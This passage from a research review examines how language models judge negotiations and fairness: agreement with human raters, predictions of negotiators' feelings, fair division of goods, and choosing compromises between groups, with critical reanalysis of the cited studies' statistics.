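| 340 | 0.68 to 0.78 |

96 transcripts are enough to show that a judge's scores track the annotators' reasonably well, and to rule out the worst lie judges. They are too few to tell whether GPT-5.2 is worse than a third annotator, whose expected correlation of 0.81 is at the edge of the interval. With 20 transcripts, the same result could come from a mediocre judge or from one nearly as good as the noise in the annotators' scores allows. The interval also doesn't account for picking the best of eight judges, which makes the lower values more likely.

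A small sample is better for detecting large offsets than small ones. If the differences between human and judge ratings have a standard deviation of one point, their average over 20 trials has a margin of error of about 0.44 points. GPT-5.2's offset of 0.63 would be distinguishable from zero, but Claude Fable 5's offset of 0.19 would not. With 96 trials, the margin would be 0.20.

These margins account only for chance in which transcripts the researchers sampled. Rating more transcripts would show more precisely how well GPT-5.2 matches the same two annotators, but testing whether it matches other people would require more annotators. The kind of transcript also matters. All 96 came from negotiations between language models, although Zhu and colleagues had also recorded business students negotiating. In *SOTOPIA*, GPT-4 agreed less with crowd workers on most dimensions when people, rather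 than language models, played the characters.

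## Predicting how the negotiators themselves felt

Predictions of how a negotiator felt are judged against participant reports, in which negotiators describe their own experience. Outside readers can decide by majority whether a negotiator was honest or deserves a good reputation, but not how a buyer felt after paying €200 for a bicycle.

### The Subjective Value Inventory

The Subjective Value Inventory is a widely used questionnaire that asks negotiators how they felt. In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) developed it by first asking students, members of the public and practitioners what they valued in a negotiation. The answers fell into 20 categories, which negotiation theorists then sorted into four kinds of feeling. The questionnaire has four questions about each kind, answered on a seven-point scale.

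| Feelings about | Sample question |
|---|---|
| The outcome | Did you feel like you forfeited or "lost" in this negotiation? |
| The self | Did you behave according to your own principles and values? |
| The process | Would you characterize the negotiation process as fair? |
| The relationship | Did the negotiation make you trust your counterpart? |

One question about the outcome also concerns fairness, asking whether the terms fit objective standards such as precedent or industry practice. The bicycle buyer might give that question a high score because similar bicycles sell for €200, but rate the fairness of the process low because the seller never responded to the point about the tyres. A rater who gives a single fairness score has to combine the two judgments.

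The price does not predict these feelings well. *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) reports a two-round study in which people who felt better after the first round wanted to negotiate with the same person again, whereas their economic results made no such difference. Those who felt better also did better economically in the second round, even after the researchers controlled for first-round economic results.

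### GPT-4 and the campsite negotiations

An early test of whether language models can predict such feelings used simpler measures. In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Deuksin Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) gave models negotiations between people playing campsite neighbours. (This is not the Kwon who trained negotiators on GPT-3's verdicts.) Each pair divided nine packages: three of food, three of water and three of firewood. A package was worth 5, 4 or 3 points to a player, depending on that player's private priorities. Afterwards the players reported on five-point scales how satisfied they were with the deal and how much they liked their partner.

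GPT-4 received one player's points and the whole conversation. It then answered four questions as if it were that player: how satisfied the player was, how much the player liked the partner, how satisfied the partner was, and how much the partner liked the player.

| What GPT-4 had to predict | Correlation with the report | Exactly right | Exactly right if always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
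| The player's satisfaction | 0.30 | 42% | 50% |
| The player's liking for the partner | 0.37 | 18% | 53% |
| The partner's satisfaction | 0.36 | 52% | 43% |
| The partner's liking for the player | 0.42 | 31% | 52% |

The last two correlations average 0.39. GPT-4 beat the trivial guess on only one of the four questions. It classed some satisfied players as dissatisfied and vice versa. When a partner had reported strong liking, GPT-4 guessed neutral or mild liking more than half the time. That would explain how its guesses about liking could have the highest correlations and still be wrong so often, since they rose and fell with the players' answers but were too low. GPT-4 erred in the opposite direction on the social conversations in *SOTOPIA*, mostly scoring characters higher than people did.

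The differences between the four correlations mean little. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 120 cases, and at that size the 95% interval is 0.13 to 0.46 for the lowest correlation and 0.26 to 0.56 for the highest. Still, it is striking that GPT-4 did no better for the player than for the partner, even though it was given only the player's points.

One reason may be that GPT-4 usually failed to add up the points. It identified who got which packages 92% of the time, but gave the player's total correctly only 8% of the time. When Kwon and colleagues told it to reason step by step, it solved such arithmetic almost perfectly, but they did not give that instruction when they asked about feelings. Current models usually reason before they answer, so they may do better than GPT-4 did.

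The prompts may also have contained a mistake. In the published list, the answer options for both questions about the partner begin and end with "extremely satisfied", even though one question is about liking the partner. This could be only a printing error, since the published breakdown of GPT-4's answers about liking has labels running from dislike to like.

A small model trained on other negotiations from the same collection did no better. Its predictions of players' satisfaction had about zero correlation with what the players reported, and for liking, it seems to have learned only to give the most common answer. There may have been too little training data, or the conversations may contain little information about how the players felt.

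### What a transcript leaves out

In a sample conversation from the campsite collection, a player gets most of what they asked for and writes, "Thank you for being so understanding!" A player might write that because they had grown fond of their partner or only to be polite.

Suppose that many different players had typed exactly the same messages. A reader can't tell them apart, so the best possible prediction is the average of their feelings. This limits the correlation that any reader, human or model, can reach:

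highest correlation = √(share of the variation in feelings that the transcript accounts for)

If the transcript accounts for a quarter of the variation in how players felt, no reader's predictions can have a correlation with those feelings above √0.25 = 0.50. The rest of the variation depends on things like what a player had expected to get, how easily they are pleased, and what mood they were in beforehand. Kwon and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that predictions improve when they include players' demographics, personality and expressed emotions.

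This also makes GPT-4's cautious guesses about liking look more reasonable. When the evidence is ambiguous, a guess near the middle of the scale avoids large errors. But the best cautious guess depends on how people usually answer, and GPT-4 had no information about that. Someone who knew that players tend to rate their partners generously would have guessed higher.

Noise in the reports lowers the limit further. A player who hesitates between "slightly satisfied" and "extremely satisfied" may choose either. Researchers can reduce the noise in a panel's ratings by adding raters, but for one player's feelings they have to add questions instead. Suppose, as an invented example, that two questions about the same feeling correlate at 0.40. A single question then has a reliability of 0.40, and even a perfect prediction of the feeling would correlate with the answer at only √0.40 = 0.63. GPT-4's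 0.30 would be about half of that limit. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of four such questions has a reliability of 0.73, which raises the limit to 0.85. The four-question scales of the Subjective Value Inventory would therefore make a fairer test.

### How well people guess

People might do no better than the models' low correlation of 0.3. Kwon and colleagues had five experts rate the replies that models wrote in negotiations, but did not ask them to guess how the players felt. Two experiments from 2026 give indirect evidence that people find such guesses hard.

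In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain between a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake and a small-business owner who wanted it. Participants in the control group estimated the other side's satisfaction with the agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, but reported an average of only 4.90 for their own. Almost everyone in the group was also somebody's partner, so accurate guesses would have averaged about the same as the reports. Negotiators therefore overestimated their partners' satisfaction by about 0.7 points on average, even though they had just taken part in the conversation.

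The two questions were worded differently, which may account for some of the gap. The averages also don't show whether people could tell satisfied partners from dissatisfied ones. The correlation between people's guesses and their partners' own answers would show this, and it can be calculated from data of this kind.

The second experiment, in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), compared professional mediators with a system built on GPT-4o. Thirty-eight students prepared for an imagined dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Each student talked privately for eight to ten minutes with either a mediator or the system. The system also predicted the student's preferences and attitudes, such as which issues mattered most to them, using features drawn from the Subjective Value Inventory.

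The system's predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the human mediators. This measure gives extra weight to large misses. The comparison favors the system in one respect, because one of its components only made predictions, while the mediators also had to run the conversation. The mediators and the system also talked to different students. Both mostly had to infer what someone wanted before a negotiation, which people will often say outright if asked, rather than how they felt after one.

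There is no good reason to think people would have done much better than GPT-4 on the campsite negotiations, but there is also no direct evidence that they wouldn't have. A proper test would give several people the same conversations and the same four questions, then compare each person's guesses with the players' reports.

### Satisfaction in the MIT competition

In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, a bargaining agent's ranking depended partly on the impression it left on the other side. Agents negotiated only with one another, so the opposing agent, rather than a person, filled in the Subjective Value Inventory.

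As a check, 259 people also took part in 1,550 negotiations in the first version of the study. The ratings from human and model counterparts correlated at 0.54. In a revised version, with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, the correlation was 0.58. Vaccaro and colleagues call this strong and take it as a sign that their findings also apply to negotiations involving people.

The first version of the paper is unclear about what was correlated with what, which makes the correlation hard to interpret. The text describes a comparison between ratings by agents and ratings by people. According to the caption of the relevant plot, each point is a human participant, although other plots in the study show agents. These descriptions would be consistent if "participant" meant the person who wrote an agent's instructions. Each point would then be an agent, with its average rating from people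 on one axis and its average rating from other agents on the other. This reading is more likely, but the paper does not confirm it.

On either reading, a point must be an average over several negotiations, since there were about six for every person who took part. Averages nearly always agree better than single ratings, as they did for Contreras's 25 chatbots. Suppose that each agent's human score is the average of six people's reports, and that the reports of any two people who faced the same agent correlate at 0.10. The reliability of the average is then

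6(0.10) / (1 + 5(0.10)) = 0.40

and the highest correlation one could expect is √0.40 = 0.63. A correlation of 0.54 would be 85% of that maximum, an excellent result for ranking agents. But the same model ratings would correlate with a single person's report at only 0.54 × √(0.10/0.40) = 0.27, which is no better than GPT-4 did with the campsite players. The 0.10 is a guess, but some such gap is likely, because people differ a good deal in how they react to the same agent.

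If each point instead represented a person who had negotiated with several agents, the correlation would also depend on how generously that person rated, so it would be weaker evidence about whether model counterparts can identify the agents people like dealing with.

One of the competition's main findings, that agents with warmer instructions left their counterparts more satisfied, depends on these ratings. The finding held in both price haggling and negotiations over several issues. GPT-4.5 scored the instructions for warmth, and a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, played the agents and reported their satisfaction. People probably do prefer a friendly negotiator, but models may overvalue friendly wording, as the AI judges in the study of emotional support seemed to. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation in people's ratings, so such a bias is possible. A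 more direct check would be to test whether warmth also raised people's ratings.

One of the agents most successful at claiming value used a hidden instruction to trick opponents into revealing what they would offer, then pressed them with the question "how am I supposed to do that?" It ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. This rating is easier to believe, because few people would enjoy being treated that way.

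Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the questionnaire without human participants in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* To study what happens when a seller opens with a high price, they had models play buyer and seller in 322 negotiations per condition and answer all 16 questions afterwards. The answers can show how a simulated buyer responds, but not whether models can predict how human negotiators feel.

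Comparing those scores with human ones also requires correcting a scoring error. For two questions, such as whether the negotiator "lost", a low answer means high satisfaction, so the answer has to be reversed. Takenami and colleagues did this by subtracting it from 7, but a scale from 1 to 7 requires subtracting from 8. Their scores for feelings about the outcome and the self are therefore a quarter of a point too low, though this doesn't affect comparisons between their own conditions.

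### Asking the parties

When the negotiators are still available, a model can interview them instead of guessing from the transcript. Yang and Nyarko tested this with an "information fiduciary", their term for a third party that each side can trust with secrets. In their treatment group, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately after they had agreed on a deal, then proposed a revised one. The revision took effect only if both accepted it, so neither could be forced into a worse deal. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs.

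Participants in this group rated the final agreement's fairness to both sides at 5.55 out of 7, compared with 4.84 in the control group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.32 to 1.10 points. But the proposals kept the original price in 73 of 75 pairs, so a rater who judged fairness by price would have seen almost no difference between the groups.

The proposals added other terms, such as a payment date, help with transferring the domain, or written assurances about it. Few of the original agreements contained anything besides a price, and most of the extra clauses merely restated the price or who would own the domain. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, and help with the transfer in 95. The original agreements alone would not have shown a model that these things mattered to anyone.

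A buyer who needs a domain by a certain date will hide the deadline while the price is open, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. Revealing it is much safer once the price is fixed. A negotiation transcript therefore records only what people chose to show an opponent, and may omit what a rater would need to judge how fair the deal felt to the negotiators.

It was easier to learn what participants wanted in these interviews than it would be in real life, because they were playing roles with written interests and could paste in text from their confidential instructions. The interviewer also suggested possible terms after inviting people to speak freely, which may have prompted some of the wishes they expressed.

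The higher fairness ratings may also partly reflect the pleasure of being consulted, or of being offered something described as good for both sides. The control group was not interviewed, as Yang and Nyarko acknowledge. The two groups rated the clarity of their agreements almost the same, which is evidence against a general lift in ratings, but those ratings were already above 6 out of 7 and had little room to rise. Interviewing a control group without then offering it a proposal would separate the effect of the terms from that of the attention.

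Bergen and Kraus's results suggest that an interviewer's manner can change what people report. The first version of their system affirmed what students said in 37% of its messages, compared with 19% for human mediators. After talking to the system, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (+0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who had talked to a human mediator rated them as less important (−0.36). An interviewer who keeps agreeing may leave people more attached to their demands, and so more likely to feel that a compromise is unfair, but the study did not measure fairness and its students did not go on to negotiate.

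This is weak evidence, because the samples were small and the published survey averages are consistent with only 15 and 11 respondents, although 20 and 18 people took part. The system's rate of affirmation fell to 17% after it was instructed to challenge vague answers, but Bergen and Kraus do not report whether students then became more flexible. They did ask students to rate the issues before and after the conversation. Yang and Nyarko asked about fairness only at the end, so they can't separate how fair the original deal had felt from the effects of the interview and the proposal.

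## Choosing a fair division of goods

A rater can also judge an outcome without knowing how the parties behaved or felt. In a division problem, the rater learns what several goods are worth to each person and decides who should get what. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested four language models on ten such problems that people had already answered. People often chose a division that made everyone equally well off. The models rarely proposed one, although two of them usually picked it when it was on a list of options.

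### Five ideas of a good division

Hosseini and Khanna use an example with two people and three goods to illustrate the main concepts, several of which GPT-3 had to apply in the textbook games. The first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35 points, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. Nobody can split a good, but whoever divides them may throw one away. Each person's result is the total value they place on the goods they receive.

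| Concept | What it requires | Division that meets it | Value to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equitability | The gap between the best-off and worst-off person is as small as possible | Third good to the first person, first good to the second | 35, 35 |
| Envy-freeness | Nobody would rather have someone else's goods | First good to the first person, second good to the second | 45, 40 |
| Rawlsian maximin | The worst-off person gets as much as possible | First good to the first person, the other two to the second | 45, 65 |
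| Greatest total welfare | The sum of everyone's values is as high as possible | First and third goods to the first person, second good to the second | 80, 40 |
| Pareto optimality | Nobody can gain without someone else losing | Both the maximin and the total-welfare division | 45, 65 or 80, 40 |

In the equitable division, nobody gets the second good, and each person ends up with 35 points. But the first person envies the second, who has the good that the first person values at 45. In the envy-free division, each person gets their favourite good, and nobody gets the third good.

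Giving the third good to the second person raises the total but makes the first person envious, since the first person values their own share at 45 and the other's two goods at 55. Giving it to the first person raises the total to its maximum of 120 but makes the second person envious. Every division that hands out all three goods leaves someone envious, so the rater has to decide which kind of fairness matters most.

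Equitability also assumes that 35 points mean as much to one person as to the other. Envy-freeness does not need this assumption, because each person only has to compare the bundles by their own values.

### What people and models proposed

Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, gave the ten problems to students of economics and law. They ran at least part of the study in classes at the University of Bonn. The published percentages are consistent with 267 answers to most problems and 216 to the two with the most goods. Each problem has two or three people and three to six goods. Three of the problems also include a small sum of money that can top up someone's share.

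Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest division, 100 times per problem. The table shows how people answered nine of the problems.

| Problem | Division with the smallest gap | People who chose it | Leading alternative | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49, 48 | 70% | 49, 53 | 23% |
| 2 | 45, 45, 45 | 26% | 47, 48, 43 | 26% |
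| 4 | 31, 31, 31 | 16% | 32, 33, 32 | 64% |
| 5 | 45, 45, 45 | 9% | 52, 48, 51 | 50% |
| 6 | 45, 45, 45 | 33% | 48, 60, 52 | 28% |
| 7 | 45, 45, 45 | 55% | 45, 40, 50 | 13% |
| 8 | 45 each, plus equal money | 19% | 48, 60, 52, plus money | 32% |
| 9 | 43, 43, 43 | 30% | 60, 54, 49 | 34% |
| 10 | 44, 44, 44 | 19% | 44, 45, 44 | 21% |

In problem 3, the most popular answer gave values of 40, 52 and 52, and people's five most common answers included no equitable division.

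Many people accepted a loss for the sake of equality. In problem 9, 30% gave everyone 43 points when all three could have had at least 49. In problem 10, 19% threw away a unit of money so that nobody would be one point ahead. But a majority chose perfect equality only in problem 7. In problem 5, half of the respondents preferred a division that left a gap of four points and made everyone better off.

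Over all ten problems, 31% of people's answers had the smallest possible gap, compared with 6.5% to 8.5% of answers from the different models. The models mostly proposed an equitable division only where it was also envy-free, as in problem 1. In problem 6, people chose the equitable division most often, but GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. In problem 7, GPT-4o proposed it eight times, Gemini twice, and Claude and Llama never. No model proposed it in problem 8 or 10.

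The models differed in what they proposed instead. Llama chose a division with the highest possible total 36% of the time, compared with 12% for people. In problem 6, this usually meant giving one person 20 points and another 97. Claude chose envy-free divisions slightly more often than people did (51% versus 44%). In problem 2, many people chose the envy-free division and just as many chose equality, but Claude chose the envy-free division 77 times out of 100 and rarely chose equality.

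In a statistical test, every model's answers were distributed differently from people's on each problem. The test is demanding, because even a model that always gave people's most common answer would fail it. The models' low rates of choosing equality in problems 6 and 7 are clearer evidence of a mismatch, since equality was people's most common answer to both.

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) found a similar preference for high totals in a much larger test without human raters. They asked versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide goods "fairly" in tens of thousands of randomly generated problems. The models' divisions achieved 92% to 94% of the highest possible total value on average. They scored 17% to 36% on a lenient measure of freedom from envy, which lets each person ignore one good in the other's bundle.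 An algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's values scored 100% on this measure and achieved 86% of the highest total.

The models were not allowed to write out any reasoning, and the easiest rule to apply without it is to give each good to whoever values it most. The models may therefore have reached high totals partly because other rules were harder to apply. Difficulty is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-4o and Gemini did better at limiting envy when the prompt posed the same requirement as a mathematical puzzle, without mentioning fairness or goods. Describing the goods as heirlooms for siblings or machines for company teams made little difference.

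### Picking from a menu

Hosseini and Khanna also gave the models four or five finished divisions and asked them to pick the fairest. Most of the options were people's most common answers. GPT-4o now chose perfect equality more than 60% of the time in each of the five problems tested, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. In problem 6, both chose it more than 80% of the time, although they had proposed it only once in 200 combined attempts.

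A model that is given a menu of divisions doesn't have to search for one. In problem 6, each of four goods can go to any of three people or to nobody, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible divisions. Apart from throwing everything away, only one of them makes everyone equally well off. Problem 5 has six goods, which gives 4,096 possible divisions. The models' explanations show that they often handed out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly. This tends to produce a high total value and sometimes avoids envy, but it would produce equality only by luck.

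A test with personas, in which the prompt told the model that it cared about a particular concept, supports this explanation. When the concept was total welfare, Claude found the highest total in 99% to 100% of its answers, depending on the problem. When the concept was equality, Claude proposed an equal division in 0% to 9%. GPT-4o did so about 17% of the time, and the other two models hardly ever did. The models did about equally well when the prompt gave them the concept as an explicit objective instead. Claude could follow such an instruction when the division was easy to find, and it could recognise an equal division on a menu, so its main difficulty was probably finding one.

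A language model may therefore recognise a division that people call fair but fail to propose one itself. To find out which of two settlements people would consider fairer, it is better to show the model both than to ask it for its own settlement and see which of the two is closer to it.

But the menu did not always bring the models' answers closer to people's. In problem 5, GPT-4o and Claude chose equality more than 80% of the time, while only 9% of people had proposed it. A model that never chose equality would have been much closer to the human rate. The human respondents had proposed their own divisions, and a menu might have changed their answers too. Without human answers to the same menu, it is unclear how well the models' choices match people's.

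Gemini and Llama chose perfect equality less than 2% of the time, even when it was an option. When Hosseini and Khanna offered only unequal divisions for problem 2, Gemini picked the most unequal one 93% of the time and Llama picked it 73% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude mostly picked the least unequal one. Only some of the models could therefore recognise what people call fair, so each model needs to be tested for this ability.

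Adding information to the prompt also changed the models' choices. When the prompt stated what share of people had chosen each option, GPT-4o picked equality less often in problem 5, which brought its choices closer to people's. When the prompt explained which fairness concepts each option met, Llama's most common answer changed to an equal division in four of the five problems, while the other models moved towards maximin. Hosseini and Khanna suspect that the models were reacting to words such as "equitable" and "maximin".

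### Wording, format and the model's own stake

The word "fair" strongly affected what the models proposed. When the prompt asked instead for the "most desirable" division, one acceptable to everyone, or just "an allocation", all four models defaulted to the division with the highest total. A negotiation study that asks for an "acceptable" settlement may therefore measure something quite different from fairness.

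The answer format also affected which division the models chose. In the main experiment, the models answered freely, and a second prompt then asked them to put their answer into a fixed format. When a single prompt asked for the formatted answer directly, the most common answer changed in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. With the single prompt, Gemini gave the same answer to problem 5 in 99 of 100 attempts, but only seven times after the researchers listed the goods in a different order. Repeating one prompt many times can make a model's answer look much more stable than it is.

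Problems 6 and 9 are nearly identical, except that in problem 9 the respondent is one of the people receiving goods. People chose equality about as often in both (33% and 30%), but the models' answers changed more. As an outsider, Claude most often gave that person 60 points. When Claude was that person, it took 40 points in 88 of 100 attempts and threw away a good that was worth 20 to itself and almost nothing to the others. The share in GPT-4o's most common answer fell from 60 points to 20. In another problem, however, GPT-4o raised its own share from 43 points to 52, so being a recipient did not consistently raise or lower the share a model gave itself.

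### A test with newer models

The human answers date from 2007, and newer models have since replaced the four that Hosseini and Khanna tested. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used newer human answers and several newer models, but asked both people and models to judge divisions instead of proposing them. Each of 150 people imagined being one of four pirates who shared ten items. In one example, the whole treasure was worth $236 to the participant, who received a trophy and a jacket worth $73 together, more than a quarter of the total ($59). Each person judged whether their share was acceptable in ten such divisions, and the models answered the same questions in the same order.

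The models gave the same answer as the matched person 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the test, reached 61%, while Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4 reached 67%. Agreement was limited partly because people who saw the same question disagreed with each other. When Han and colleagues compared the models with the most common human answer to each question, GPT-5.6-Terra matched it 68% of the time and Phi-4 82%. The most common answer is a noisy standard, because only about four people answered each question.

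People said their share was acceptable 73% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5.6-Terra. The gap was much smaller when they were asked whether they would rather keep their share or swap with another pirate. People chose to keep it 31% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 26%.

Most of the models tended to apply a fixed rule. They nearly always accepted envy-free divisions and usually rejected those that met only a weaker standard, which people accepted about half the time. When a swap would have benefited both sides, every model made it more than 80% of the time, while people made it less than half the time. Han and colleagues warn that an agent this strict could turn down a settlement that its user would accept.

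The two studies cannot show whether newer models have become stricter, although this result looks like the opposite of the earlier one, in which models tolerated large inequalities. Both the role and the task changed, since the older models were dividing goods among other people and the newer ones were judging a share of their own.

### Playing fairly and judging fairness

Bargaining games test a different ability, since a model can make fair offers without judging fairness as people do. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then had groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro agents play the same games. Players knew what the chips were worth to them, but mostly not what they were worth to others. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible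 joint gain and the models achieved up to 62%.

People and models reached similar totals but bargained differently. People made offers that looked fairer but were rejected more often, while the models made more generous offers and usually accepted one another's. People and models never played each other, so the difference in acceptance may come from who received the offers as well as from the offers themselves.

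Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, tested openly available models on the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to offer another and keeps the whole sum if the other refuses. A purely selfish player would offer nothing, but most of the models offered close to half. Giving a model a detailed persona made little difference to its offers, except with Google's Gemma 3, where personas explained about two-thirds of the variation.

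The offers depended heavily on the model's role. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% of the money when it advised the player, but offered about 44% when it was the player. Offers also fell towards zero when the researchers rewrote the game as a currency trade, in which a trader chooses what discount to offer an institutional buyer. Cook and colleagues treat the two games as equivalent because the trader also earns most by offering nothing. But someone who would share a windfall with a stranger has no obvious reason to give an institutional buyer a discount, so the drop in offers does not show that the models' earlier fairness was superficial.

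Gemma 3's behavior as a player differed widely from its judgments. Given no persona, it offered the other player nothing in the dictator game. In the pirate test, when Gemma 3 saw only its own share, it accepted 4% of a set of roughly proportional divisions, while people accepted 80%.

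## Choosing the best compromise between groups

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked crowd workers and five language models to choose the best compromise from three proposals that would help different groups by different amounts. Most people rejected the proposal with the largest total benefit when it left one group with almost nothing. The better models did so more consistently, but they often failed to choose a proposal that was best under both of the rules the study compared.

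### Adding or multiplying the benefits

In one scenario, a health department considers proposals that would lower the average cost of a medical visit for three groups of equal size.

| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal one saves one group $51 and the others $1 each, which is worse by either measure.

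Proposal two wins under the utilitarian rule, which adds up the benefits, while proposal three wins under the Nash product, which multiplies them. The Nash product comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, in which rational parties settle on the agreement with the highest product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Moore and colleagues therefore use it to represent contractualism, the view that a good arrangement is one that everyone concerned would agree to.

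The product depends on proportional changes in each group's saving. Switching from proposal two to proposal three multiplies the first group's saving by 51 and roughly halves the other two, so the product becomes 13 times as large. Anyone who applies the product rule also has to decide what counts as a gain of zero, because that choice can change which proposal has the higher product. If both proposals saved every group a further $100, proposal two would have the higher product (about 4.1 million to 3.4 million) as well as the higher sum (503 to 453).

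### How much the scenarios can distinguish

In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The rules gave different answers in 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios, or 0.8%. In another set, with benefits drawn at random between 1 and 101, the rules differed in about 17% of scenarios. From each set, Moore and colleagues sampled 18 scenarios in which the rules differed and 16 in which they agreed. They presented each scenario in four versions, where the benefit was a cheaper visit, a shorter wait, a shorter journey or a longer life.

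With only three possible benefits and groups of equal size, adding the benefits and multiplying them can favor different proposals in only one case, apart from ties. In that case, one proposal gives the groups 1, 101 and 101, and the other gives each group 51. The main set therefore tests whether people will leave one group with almost nothing for the sake of a larger total. Someone who simply prefers equal shares, or who follows maximin, would give the same answers as someone who multiplies.

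Moore and colleagues also compared the product with maximin and with a rule that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum. They report that people preferred the product's choice when these rules led to a different one. But when the penalty had a weight of 0.2 or 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalised sum led to the same choice as the product in every main-set scenario they analysed, so people's answers fit both rules equally well.

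### What people chose, with and without charts

The participants were experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk. To qualify, they had to correctly answer all 13 questions about reading charts, and 646 of 3,239 candidates did. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants, and every participant judged four scenarios.

Nine numbers are hard to compare at a glance, so three of the groups also saw charts. One was a stacked bar chart in which each proposal's total area represented the sum. The other showed each proposal as a three-dimensional box, with one side for each group, so that its volume represented the product. Participants could rotate the boxes.

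| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the remaining proposal | Chose the shared favourite when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |

People favoured the compromise with the highest product in every condition, and did so more often with charts than without. The area chart, which shows the sum, increased this preference the most, so people were probably not just picking the biggest shape.

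The charts mostly reduced the share of answers that neither rule supports, from 29% to between 12% and 16%. Among people who followed one of the two rules, 76% chose the product's proposal without charts and 79% to 87% with them. The charts seem to have helped people understand the numbers more than they changed anyone's idea of a good compromise. Screening may explain part of the improvement, because the supplement at one point describes the chart-reading test as a way to screen people for the chart conditions. If the group without charts skipped the test, that group may also have been less careful.

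Other research supports the finding that people dislike ranking outcomes by total well-being alone. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), 87% of participants were willing to give up some total well-being for more equality, and how much they would give up was unrelated to their politics.

### What the models chose

The five models, all now superseded, answered the same questions. They read worked calculations of each proposal's area, volume or both instead of seeing charts. The table shows the choices they made without these calculations, except in the last column.

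| Respondent | Product's proposal | Sum's proposal | Remaining proposal | Shared favourite when the rules agreed | The same, with the volume aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 0% | 12% | 40% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93% | 0% | 7% | 45% | 70% |
| Claude 2.1 | 94% | 0% | 6% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 1% | 25% | 30% | 58% |
| davinci-002 | 28% | 39% | 33% | 20% | 20% |

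GPT-4 did not choose the proposal selected by the sum in any condition, while 11% to 18% of human answers were for it, so a researcher who asked only GPT-4 would have missed this minority.

The models' stronger preference for the product comes partly from how the researchers recorded answers. They asked each model every question ten times but counted one answer per question, apparently the most frequent. If ten people each chose with the probabilities in the first row and only their most frequent choice counted, the product's proposal would win about 78% of the time, not far from GPT-4's 88%.

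When the rules agreed, GPT-4 without help did about as well as people without charts. Moore and colleagues report that people beat random guessing here and GPT-4 did not, but the difference in significance is mostly because people gave 132 answers and GPT-4 gave 40. A clear gap appeared only with the area aid, when people chose the shared favourite about three-quarters of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-4. This comparison is not quite fair to GPT-4, because people saw a chart while the model got a paragraph of arithmetic. In the scenarios with random benefits, GPT-4 chose the shared favourite more often than chance in every condition.

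The aids also affected some models differently from people. When GPT-3.5 read the calculation of the sums, it chose the proposal with the highest product less often (42% of the time, down from 74%) and the one with the highest sum more often (25%, up from 1%). The area chart had shifted people's choices in the opposite direction. The weakest model, davinci-002, gave the same distribution of answers whatever help it received, probably because it was choosing proposals by their position.

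### Misreading people or following another rule

A model's choice may differ from people's because its arithmetic is poor. Moore and colleagues checked this by asking the models which proposal had the largest area or volume. GPT-4 answered these questions much better than chance, so it could apply either rule when told to.

The main question asks for the model's own verdict, so it can't show whether a model that disagrees with people misjudges what they prefer or applies a rule of its own. Researchers could also ask the model which proposal most people would choose. If it predicts this correctly but chooses a different proposal itself, it is applying its own rule, and its predictions could be used in place of a human panel. A wrong prediction would show that the model misjudges people's preferences.

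Alternatively, a model may have no stable rule. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models judging shares of pirate treasure. The criteria the models cited depended more on the wording of the question than on the properties of the division, except when the division was envy-free. Differences between studies suggest the same. The models tested by Cookson and colleagues came close to the highest possible total when asked to divide goods "fairly", but GPT-4, when asked for the "best compromise", never picked the highest total in cases where the rules led to different choices. However, the studies tested different models, and choosing from three proposals is much easier than constructing a division.

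A model's explanation is weak evidence of the rule it used unless the explanation fits its answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) used a judge to identify the procedure that a model described, and separately calculated what the model's solution achieved.

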